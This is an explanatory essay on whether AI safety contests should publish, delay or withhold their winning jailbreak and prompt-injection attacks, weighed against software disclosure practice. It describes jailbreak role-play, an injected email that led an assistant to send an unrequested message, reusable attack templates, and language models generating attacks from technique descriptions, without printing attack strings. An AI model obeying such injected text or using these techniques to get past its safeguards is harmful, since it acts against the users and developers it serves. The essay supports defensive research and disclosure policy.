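# Publishing or Withholding the Winning Attacks from AI Safety Contests

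## Safety contests and the attack records they leave

A safety contest rewards people for making an AI system break its rules, or for defending the system while others try. The systems are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as sending email, editing code or clicking through web pages. AI companies and government institutes back these contests because a fixed list of test attacks becomes outdated as real attackers invent new ones and tailor them to particular targets. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that measures the security of AI systems, makes this case in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

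Contests produce many attacks. HackAPrompt, an early contest, drew more than 600,000 from thousands of competitors, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). When a contest closes, its organizers hold an attack corpus, which consists of the collected inputs and labels showing which ones succeeded against which system. The organizers must then decide who else can see it.

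### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, if a developer trains a model never to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking for the lines of a foul-mouthed pirate in a play. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue compiled for the US standards institute NIST, lists this kind of role-play among the standard techniques. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests with little change, so the pirate role-play would be universal only if it also worked for the other things the developer had forbidden.

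A prompt injection is text written to override the instructions a model should follow. It works because an application combines its own instructions and other people's text into one input, and models do not reliably distinguish between the two. In a direct injection, the user types the overriding text, for example by telling a translation app to write a poem instead. HackAPrompt used direct injection. Participants had to make a model assigned another task print a fixed, harmless phrase about having been hacked.

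In an indirect injection, an attacker puts instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest built on this kind of attack. One successful entry looked like a chatty note from a colleague asking for a favor. When the simulated user asked an email assistant about the inbox, the assistant did the favor by sending a message that the user had not requested.

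People confuse jailbreaks with injections, and the literature does not fully agree on the terms. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), draws the clearest distinction. It defines a jailbreak by its goal, getting past the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding someone's instructions. If an attacker overrides a shop's instructions to make its support bot recommend a competitor, that is an injection but not a jailbreak. A jailbreak sent to a model with no application around it is not an injection, because there are no instructions to override.

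The difference matters for publication because the organizers of an injection contest can pick a harmless goal, so that the answers they store hurt nobody. A jailbreak contest has less room for this, since a successful record may contain the forbidden answer itself. But attackers can adapt an injection written for a harmless goal to do harm. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite successful contest emails to try to delete calendar entries, and 45% of the rewritten attacks worked on GPT-4o.

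Evasion, which is older than either, means altering an input so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, puts it in the wrong one. In the textbook example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign cause a vision system to misread it, though a driver still reads it correctly. People were already evading spam filters by 2004. Language models can face the same problem when they use guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. If a contest includes a guard model, a winning attack has to evade it and still work on the model it protects.

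### What one record holds

The public HackAPrompt data have a row for each attempt. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025), a study that reused the data, lists columns including the difficulty level, the application's instructions, the participant's input, the model's name and answer, the target answer, a success label, a time and a session number. LLMail-Inject's records also show how far each attack got, from reaching the assistant to evading the defenses to triggering the intended action. Details vary between contests, but seven fields cover most of what they record.

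| Field | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker | Privacy or legal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Training a guard model; testing the next model | Copying or adapting it | It is the participant's own writing |
| Target model | Shows whose system needs fixing | Shows where to aim | Exposes a named company's weakness |
| Scenario, including active defenses | Rebuilding the test | Shows which defenses the attack beats | May reveal confidential instructions or software |
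| Model response | Checking the success label | In a jailbreak contest, possibly the harmful answer itself | Possibly unlawful content; developers' terms on reuse |
| Success label | Measuring and training | Picks out what works | Little |
| Time | Shows how attackers adapt | Little | Can help identify people |
| Participant | Keeps one person's near-copies from landing in both training and test data | Little | Personal data |

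Removing the success labels from a corpus would do little to make it safer. By Damianakis and Psounis's count, only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and to a 2024 contest at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference, achieved their objective. Someone with the inputs but no labels would therefore have to try about fifty to find one that works, which is tedious by hand but easy with a script. Defenders would lose the labels too, and they need them for measurement.

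Organizers can replace names with numbers before publishing attack records, as LLMail-Inject's organizers did, but this may not be enough to protect contestants' privacy. If a contest also had a live leaderboard of named teams, anyone who saved the page could try to match its solve times to the published timestamps. Coarser timestamps would help, but they would make the records somewhat less useful for studying how attackers adapt.

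Legal permission to publish entries is easiest to get before anyone enters. LLMail-Inject's rules had participants grant an irrevocable license that covered public datasets. The rules also disclaimed responsibility for what visitors to a public website might do with the entries. A developer's terms of service may separately forbid some uses of the stored answers, such as training other language models on HackAPrompt's ChatGPT answers, as the contest's third-placed team suggested.

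### Strings, templates, techniques and statistics

"Publishing the attacks" can mean at least four things. An attack string is the exact text that a participant sent. A template is a string with the request removed, so that anyone can insert another. A technique is a general description of the trick, such as role-play or disguising text as a message from the system's operator. A statistical summary contains only counts and rates. Organizers can release any of these and withhold the rest.

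Attack strings do the least lasting damage because many are fragile. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts in their data that worked only some of the time, and they warn that prompts may stop working as models change. Templates apply more widely. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan, 63 nearly identical attacks built on one template covered 21 of 41 scenarios and nine models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe that template only in outline to prevent misuse.

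Techniques are less safe to publish than they look, even though most have been public for years, because a language model can now turn a description into a finished attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues distilled successful entries into twelve families of technique, wrote them into a prompt, and had GPT-5.4 generate 500 new attacks from it. Ninety worked against GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and ten against GPT-5.2 (2%). Nobody refined the failed attacks, and doing so would probably have raised these rates.

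Statistics carry the least risk. CAISI published its account of the Arena's results without any attack strings. But even statistics can be useful to attackers. Schulhoff and colleagues counted which words appear in successful prompts, and pointed out that this knowledge could help attackers avoid detection as well as help people detect attacks.

### Attack success rate

Contests most often report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. In the Arena, participants could try an attack on a model in a chat, read the answer, and request an official verdict only if they liked it. After removing duplicates, the organizers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successes.

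- Per chat: 8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2%
- Per judged submission: 8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8%

Both are correct, and one is four times the other. Dziemian and colleagues use chats.

Repeated tries distort the picture more. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The winner had 392 sampled answers per forbidden request and needed one success among them. The rival had one answer. If a request succeeds just 1% of the time on a single try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

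1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

So the gap may reflect persistence more than skill. The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, also introduces error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But its mistakes are mostly failed attacks counted as successes on one system and the reverse on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

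Outsiders often cannot correct a bad comparison unless the experiment was logged in fine detail. If a contest publishes only its headline rates, readers must therefore trust its choice of denominator and judge. Releasing each attempt's target, time and verdict, without the attack text, would let others redo some of the calculations, though they would also need the model's answers to check the judge.

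### Why the target matters

Attack data are dual-use because, to fix a weakness, a developer needs an input that triggers it, and an attacker needs the same input to exploit it. The harm from publishing the data depends heavily on whether anyone can fix the target first.

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The developer can retrain the model or tighten its guard model for every user, so delaying publication gives the developer time to defend against the attack. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model). Its developer can release a better version but cannot patch copies already downloaded, so waiting ninety days, or even a year, leaves those copies just as vulnerable.

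This is a smaller problem for jailbreaks than for injections. People who hold the weights can train the refusals out of the model, as Vassilev and colleagues note, so a published jailbreak gives them little they could not get anyway. With an injection, the victim is someone else, such as a small firm that runs its email assistant on an open-weight model, and the attacker has no access to the firm's copy. The firm can put a guard model in front of the assistant or switch to a newer version, but only if it hears about the problem.

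Attacks can also transfer between open-weight and closed models, meaning that an attack made for one model succeeds against another. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can use full access to an open-weight model to compute attack strings, then use them against closed systems. The contest evidence mostly points the other way. CAISI reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Both findings can be true, because Vassilev and colleagues discuss strings found by automated search, while the contest collected entries from human participants. The contest result suggests that an attack that beat a well-defended closed model may do most of its damage on open-weight copies that stay vulnerable after the closed model's developer has fixed the problem.

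### The release options

From most open to least, organizers can choose among the following:

1. Full publication: the whole corpus goes online, labels included, for anyone to download.
2. Delayed publication: the corpus goes online after an embargo, the period between telling the affected developer and telling the public. Software security calls this practice coordinated disclosure, and it usually comes with a deadline.
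3. Publication of a subset, for instance only those attacks that fail against every current closed model.
4. Access on request: researchers apply for the data, or they submit a model and the organizers run the attacks on it and return a score. In the second arrangement the strings never leave the organizers' hands.
5. Selective sharing: the organizers give the data to developers, government institutes or vetted researchers of their own choosing, without publishing it.
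6. Secrecy: nobody outside the contest's own staff gets the attacks.

Real contests mix these. The Arena's organizers published 95 strings, offered testing on request, and gave the full data to two government institutes.

Organizers cannot recall attacks once they are published, but they can publish secret ones later, which is a reason to start further down the list when in doubt. That reason is weakened by the fact that participants wrote the attacks and may well have kept copies. HackAPrompt's second-placed team, for example, pointed readers of its own write-up to a file of its final entries. Organizers who want the attacks to stay private have to get participants to agree to that before the contest starts.

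## When publishing an attack helps defenders more than attackers

The release options differ in who sees the attacks, so choosing one requires some idea of whether defenders or attackers would gain more. Security experts give conflicting advice on this. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity," meaning that hiding how a system works does little to protect it. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" means that revealing information can help the enemy. In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, published a model of when each slogan is right.

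### Swire's model

Swire sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: everyone knows it already | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: depends on who can receive it |

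A map of a minefield belongs in the military cell, because it would help the enemy a lot and the army would learn little from outsiders' comments. Most contest attacks are dual-use, so they belong in the information-sharing cell. The abstract of Swire's article, forwarded to a mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure* (Farber, 2004), gives the FBI and the CIA as an example of information sharing.

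Swire concludes that secrecy works best where defenders can prove who they are and a chain of command can put fixes in place. Publication works better where a system has many third-party users, nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and nobody can order a fix. A closed model is therefore like an army, because its developer can receive a warning privately and order a fix. An open-weight model is more like open-source software, because nobody has a list of the firms running it. Attacks on open-weight models also stay dangerous the longest, so publishing a warning does the most harm where private warnings are least practical.

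Swire also explains why secrecy usually protects computers less well than it protects forts. His example, in the earlier draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but if that intruder survives and tells others, they will avoid it. Attackers can probe software, including language models, repeatedly and with little effort, so they soon learn about its hidden defenses. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena about one chat in thirty succeeded, so withholding the winning entries would be more likely to delay a skilled and patient attacker than to stop one. In Swire's example, the defender's best response is to keep filling in old pits and digging new ones, so that what intruders have learned is no longer useful. Only the developer of a closed language model can keep changing its defenses for every user.

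The model requires organizers to estimate how much attackers learn, and they may get this wrong. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), Adam Shostack objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire had allowed, and that people who guess too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. Shostack added that outsiders cannot easily tell how well the underground market in attack information works. Contest organizers have the same problem because they can count downloads of their own dataset but not copies of the same attack on private forums.

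### Why AI might differ from software

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that those arguments applied to AI and offered a more detailed framework for deciding whether to publish.

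On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and whether those attackers could use it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For an attack string that zone is wide, because applying it may take no more skill than pasting text into a box. A description of a technique used to take more skill to apply, but it now takes less because a language model can write working attacks from a description, as LLMail-Inject's organizers showed.

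Researchers often add that someone else will publish soon, so their own paper changes nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse. They think researchers should ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt, because otherwise each can justify publishing by saying that others will.

On the defenders' side, the questions are whether defenders would have found the problem themselves, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can be distributed. These considerations favor publishing software flaws, because developers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one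 building at a time.

Governments face a similar choice about disclosing weaknesses in places such as nuclear power plants. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) found that when to share such information depends on whether attackers already know it and whether the government can use openness to get the weaknesses fixed.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like locks, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. When criminals cloned a chief executive's voice to order a payment by telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Automated detection may not solve this, since attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. Large technology companies, often the main defenders, are also likely to discover the same insights themselves, so they gain less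 from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

Contest attacks fit this argument only partly. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT existed, mainly about AI as a weapon against people, whereas a jailbreak or injection exploits a flaw in the AI system itself. That makes it more like a software bug, and a fix to a closed model can spread as fast as a software patch, but it usually works less well. Blocking one injection does not correct the model's underlying failure to separate instructions from other text, so many similar injections tend to keep working. Open-weight models are also hard to fix for the same reason as locks, because each owner must replace their own copy.

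### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the categories it lists correspond to things a contest might release. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal virus or, here, an attack string. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as an attack technique, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public.

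The attention hazard is easy to overlook in a contest report. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and does not know which are worth the effort. With a table ranking well-known techniques by success rate, they can skip that search, even if every technique in it is years old. But Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. If an organizer announces that one unnamed technique beat every model and is too dangerous to describe, attackers have a reason to look for it.

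### An inequality for publication against selective sharing

Secrecy from everyone is rarely the real alternative to publication, because organizers can almost always send the attacks to the affected developer and a few trusted researchers. The comparison should therefore count only what publication adds. Five quantities are enough for a rough version:

- D, the extra defenders: people who would act on the data and would not get it through selective sharing.
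- b, the average harm that each of them prevents.
- A, the extra attackers: people who misuse the attack only because of the publication, assumed here to do so once a month each.
- h, the average harm per misuse, counting failed attempts as zero.
- T, the number of months until the attack stops working.

Publication is better for security than selective sharing when

D × b > A × h × T.

Time appears only on the right side of the inequality because defenders can keep learning from an attack after it stops working, for instance by training a guard model to catch similar attacks. If the selectively shared data would leak anyway, A shrinks. The inequality leaves out non-security benefits, such as better science, which Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside.

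The table below uses illustrative numbers to compare two attacks. One is a weak injection that a closed model's developer can block within a month. The other is a universal jailbreak that also works on open-weight models, and people keep using copies of those models for two years. The first four rows after the heading give both attacks the same values unless there is a clear reason for them to differ.

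| | Weak injection, closed model | Universal jailbreak, open-weight models too |
|---|---|---|
| D | 200 | 200 |
| b | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A | 100 | 100 |
| h | $200 | $1,000 |
| T | 1 month | 24 months |
| Harm prevented, D × b | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm caused, A × h × T | $20,000 | $2,400,000 |

Publishing the injection prevents ten times as much harm as it causes, while publishing the jailbreak causes twelve times as much as it prevents. The results differ because the jailbreak keeps working for longer. If each misuse of the jailbreak did only $200 of harm, like the injection, publishing it would still cause $480,000 of harm, more than it would prevent. If each misuse still did $1,000 of harm but the jailbreak stopped working after a month, publishing it would cause $100,000 of harm, less than it would prevent. Publication would break even if the jailbreak worked for two months.

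However, the jailbreak result also assumes 100 extra attackers, which may be far too many. People who hold the weights can remove the model's refusals, so the extra attackers are only those who would use the published jailbreak but would not manage to remove the refusals themselves or find a copy without them. If there are eight or fewer, publishing helps defenders more than attackers, even over two years. The argument for a lower number does not apply to an injection against a firm's open-weight assistant, because the attacker does not hold the firm's copy.

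A rare disaster can outweigh the harm that defenders prevent. Suppose one misuse of the jailbreak in 100,000 contributed to a billion-dollar catastrophe. That would add $10,000 to the average harm per misuse, and one extra attacker would then cause an average of $264,000 in harm over two years, more than all 200 defenders prevent. Organizers do not need a precise estimate of A to decide against publishing jailbreaks that extract serious help with weapons.

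Publication could also help defenders more than attackers if there were more defenders. The jailbreak in the table would need 2,400 of them, which is plausible if thousands of firms run the model, but only if those firms read the data and act on it.

The two groups may also overlap. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied an online game in which players could read the attacks made on them, and found that players used the records both to repair their defenses and to reuse the attacks. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking. So A should include existing attackers who gain a better attack, as well as newcomers.

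### The case for openness

Publishing the winning attacks lets outsiders check a contest's claims. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security came to rely on "many eyes", with researchers inviting scrutiny and publishing the attacks they find. Published attacks also teach the designers of other systems which mistakes to avoid. But trusted auditors could check a contest's claims by inspecting a private collection of attacks, and the same paper reports that the field prefers graded disclosure to immediate full disclosure. The independence of such an audit depends on who picks the auditors. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, keeps the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark private and offers reviewers controlled access. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a review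 so far by one of the consortium's own member organizations, which provides some check but is not very independent.

Publication also puts pressure on developers. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes a 2004 complaint that software companies denied their bugs and left them unfixed until people began publishing them routinely. Swire's later work, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, helps explain why. A company weighs its competitive position as well as security, so it may disclose much less than would be best for the public. Organizers can apply some of this pressure by publishing each named model's score, or by setting a deadline after which they will publish the attacks. But a company can more easily dismiss a score alone, because customers cannot try the attack themselves.

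Small defenders are the hardest group to reach through selective sharing. A student with a promising defense, or a startup selling guard models, may not know anyone at the contest. Many small firms, such as one with a single email assistant, would probably never open a dataset of attacks and instead get their protection from a few vendors, whom organizers could contact directly. That is less true of researchers. Selective sharing also lets organizers favor people they already know, and Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

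Park and Park also make a mathematical argument for openness. In their model, well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine, and closed systems cost more to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers tend to earn more from a flaw, so they are more willing to pay that cost. With enough hackers, a malicious one is therefore more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one. The result assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems for free, and Park and Park say it does not immediately generalize if everyone must pay a little.

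This is a better argument for holding contests than for publishing the attacks found in them. A contest makes it easier to look for flaws and pays people who report them, and the model supports both measures. By the time the contest ends, the well-meaning side has already found the attacks, and the model does not cover what happens if the finders then publish them. Publication could still help indirectly, by making the next researcher's search easier.

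### The case for restraint

Maple and colleagues give the fullest recent argument for withholding attacks. They treat every release as irreversible and judge it by its worst realistic harm instead of its typical harm. They also note that the risk is greatest where attacks transfer easily or work on open-weight models. MLCommons therefore publishes its methods and overall results but withholds the prompts, templates and code.

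Worst-case reasoning is sensible for weapons, as the billion-dollar example suggests. Applied to everything, it is biased toward secrecy, because withholding has a worst case too: an attacker finds the same flaw independently and uses it on people who were never warned. Bostrom adds that convenient exceptions can weaken the norm of reporting the truth. Organizers who withhold a harmless injection may later find it easier to withhold an embarrassing one.

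The misuse argument is also weaker for MLCommons than for most contests. Its benchmark uses jailbreak techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find many of them elsewhere. Contests pay people to invent new attacks, the kind attackers are least likely to have.

Maple and colleagues give another reason for secrecy, unrelated to attackers. Developers who can see the test prompts can train their models to resist those prompts without making the models safer in general, which inflates the scores. This is a strong argument for keeping some attacks private, but organizers can meet it by publishing part of a corpus and reserving the rest for testing. The reserved attacks must differ from the published ones, since near-copies would also produce inflated scores.

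## Disclosure deadlines and embargoes in software security

Delayed publication has the longest record of any release option, because people who find flaws in ordinary software have relied on it since about 2000. In the inequality above, an embargo is meant to shrink T, the time an attack keeps working after publication.

In software security, the vendor is whoever makes the software, whether a company or a group of volunteers. An exploit is code or data that takes advantage of a vulnerability in that software, so it corresponds to an attack string in a safety contest.

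### How deadlines replaced secrecy

In the 1990s, vendors often left privately reported flaws unfixed, so some researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing the details immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, whether or not a patch existed. Supporters of full disclosure accept that attacks will increase, and *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) points out that they count on the increase to make vendors act faster. But until a patch is released, the attacks harm users, who did not cause the delay.

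In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports to vendors, adopted a compromise. The center would give vendors 45 days and then publish the flaw, even if they had no patch (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). The original policy (CERT/CC, 2000) allowed earlier or later publication in special cases, such as flaws that attackers were already using.

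The deadline was meant to restrain researchers as well as vendors. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC defends disclosing unpatched flaws by arguing that, without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act, and that such disclosures often include working exploits. Researchers who know that publication is coming have less reason to publish on their own, as do contest participants who have kept copies of their attacks.

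### The steps of coordinated disclosure

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions, what to do with the information and who else to tell, which everyone involved keeps asking until nothing is left to do and nobody is left to tell. In practice there are usually five steps:

1. Report: the finder tells the vendor privately. A finder who gets no answer can ask CERT/CC for help. As CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains, the center tries to verify the report before contacting the vendor, and it turns down some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the time.
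2. Confirmation: the vendor checks whether the report is accurate. If the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, the center publishes the vendor's statement too.
3. Fix: the vendor writes a patch, or finds a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature until a patch is ready.
4. Deadline: the clock starts when the finder or coordinator contacts the vendor, and does not wait for confirmation. A vendor therefore can't gain time by ignoring its email.
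5. Publication: the finder or coordinator describes the flaw publicly, and users who have not yet installed the patch learn that they should.

Until an embargo ends, details of the flaw may be shared selectively with people other than the finder and the vendor. CERT/CC gives early details to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose own products are not affected. It may also warn operators of critical infrastructure if it thinks they are at risk.

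### The rules in late 2026

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, has the best-known deadline. It has long given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, but it has often changed the rules around that deadline. After it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch nearly ready, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2021 it began waiting 30 days after a patch before publishing, to give users time to install it, according to The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021).

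On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped both additions. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team will publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it.

| | Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to publication | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | 45 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days to release a patch | Usually sooner than 45 days |
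| No patch at the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes anyway, but allows longer for hard changes, such as those to a standard |
| Negotiation | Rare exceptions; publishes early if the vendor asks | Negotiates dates when necessary |

So far, the new rule gives some vendors more time before publication and others less. If a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, Project Zero now publishes the details on day 90 instead of day 77. If the vendor patches on day 83, publication moves from day 113 to day 90.

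In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about this (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025). Early notice puts pressure on the vendor, but it also creates a small attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, because attackers learn which product has an unpatched flaw worth looking for.

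### Why a deadline brings the patch forward

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of a deadline as a game between a vendor and a public body such as CERT/CC. The public body picks T, the day it will publish the flaw (a date, not the duration in the earlier inequality). The vendor then picks τ, the day it will release a patch. Faster patches cost more to develop, so the development cost C(τ) falls as τ gets later. Users' losses from attacks, L(τ, T), rise as τ gets later, and they rise faster once the flaw is public.

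The vendor minimizes

C(τ) + λ × L(τ, T),

where λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears itself, for instance through lost sales. Society as a whole bears all of the losses, so the public body wants to minimize

C(τ) + L(τ, T).

Because λ is normally less than one, the vendor puts too little weight on users' losses and tends to patch too late. The public body cannot choose the patch date, but it can choose T, and the threat of more attacks after T gives the vendor a reason not to delay further.

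A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that developing a patch by day τ costs $3.6 million divided by τ. While the flaw is secret, users lose an average of $1,000 a day because some attackers will find it on their own. If the flaw is public, users lose $10,000 a day. The losses stop when the patch arrives, and the vendor bears a quarter of them.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Development cost | Users' losses | Total |
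|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 38 | $95,000 | $110,000 | $205,000 |

With no deadline, each day of delay costs the vendor $250, a quarter of the $1,000 in daily losses. Each day of waiting also makes the patch cheaper, and that saving doesn't fall to $250 a day until day 120, so the vendor waits until then. With a deadline on day 60, waiting one more day would save the vendor about $1,000 but cost it $2,500 in new losses. It therefore patches on day 60, which is also the best date for society. Because the threat of publication makes the vendor patch in time, nobody ever attacks a public, unpatched flaw.

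The 30-day deadline is worse than having none. On day 30 the vendor would still save about $4,000 by waiting another day, so it accepts the $2,500 and misses the deadline by eight days, during which attackers have the details. CERT/CC rejects deadlines shorter than 45 days for a similar reason. It thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet, and that a shorter limit would not realistically help.

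Arora and colleagues also show that giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch, even when a hasty patch might be a bad one. They also consider the case where some users can protect themselves with a workaround. The public body can then set an earlier deadline, but this may leave users who cannot use the workaround worse off, because they are still exposed when the vulnerability is published.

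All of this assumes that publication gives attackers something they lacked. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents another model, in which releasing an update reveals the flaw and some users choose not to install it. Disclosure can then be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. In that case they may well find the flaw anyway, so disclosing it harms users less.

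### What happens after disclosure

Evidence from real vendors supports the claim that publication speeds up patches. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to track how long vendors took to patch flaws. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. The flaws published before a patch were not chosen at random, so some may have been ones that vendors would have rushed to fix anyway. Still, the effect is large and in the direction the model predicts.

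Bilge and Dumitras studied what attackers do after disclosure. They started with public flaws and identified malicious files that exploited them. They searched old download records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software to see when those files had first appeared. In data from 2008 to 2011, they found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These are called zero-day attacks because defenders have had no days to prepare.

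The attacks had been going on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. For 15 of the 18 flaws, fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers had encountered the malicious files by then. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The upper figure probably exaggerates the effect of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras used different measures for the two periods, counting downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by anti-virus software afterwards. Vendors also often release a patch at about the same time as the details, so it is hard to say which of the two helped attackers more. And attackers had already found every flaw in the group, which is not true of most flaws that friendly researchers report. I would conclude only that attacks often rise sharply after disclosure, without giving a particular multiple.

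Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. Attackers had already been targeting some people for months, and secrecy did not protect them. Disclosure let them protect themselves, but it also exposed many other users who had not previously been targets. Bilge and Dumitras attribute researchers' long-running disagreement about this balance to a lack of good field data on both attacks and patching.

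Attackers may also respond to a disclosure before it happens. In the two weeks before the disclosure of a flaw used against the security company RSA in 2011, attackers sent the same malicious file to 15 organizations, apparently to get as much use from it as possible. An embargo can therefore cause a burst of attacks near its end if attackers know the date.

A working exploit discloses more than a description of a flaw, and is published much less often. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found that about 4% of catalogued flaws had public exploit code within a year. Attackers sometimes have working exploits before any are published. Bilge and Dumitras studied 18 flaws and could date the first public exploit for four of them. All four exploits appeared within a day of disclosure, but attackers had already been using their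 own for at least eight months.

Withholding the exploit now protects users less than it once did. According to Silvanovich, language models let attackers work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that defenders should assume exploitation begins almost as soon as the patch is out. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days for installing patches, which it thought gave users a false sense of secrecy.

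### Hacking contests: Pwn2Own and the Tianfu Cup

Hacking contests are the closest precedent for AI safety contests, because both pay people for working attacks. At Pwn2Own, which began in 2007, contestants win cash for breaking into products such as phones and web browsers. The organizers report the winning flaws to the companies before any details become public, as 9to5Mac's *China secretly used an award-winning iPhone hack to spy on Uyghur Muslims* (2021) describes. Companies normally get 90 days to fix them. The audience learns immediately that someone broke into a particular phone, but not how, so the contest can put public pressure on the company without giving attackers the method.

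Until 2017, Chinese teams won many of Pwn2Own's prizes. That year the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 complained that flaws lose their value once public and said researchers and their knowledge should "stay in China", according to Threatpost. The government then barred Chinese citizens from contests abroad, according to The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy*. A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, began in 2018.

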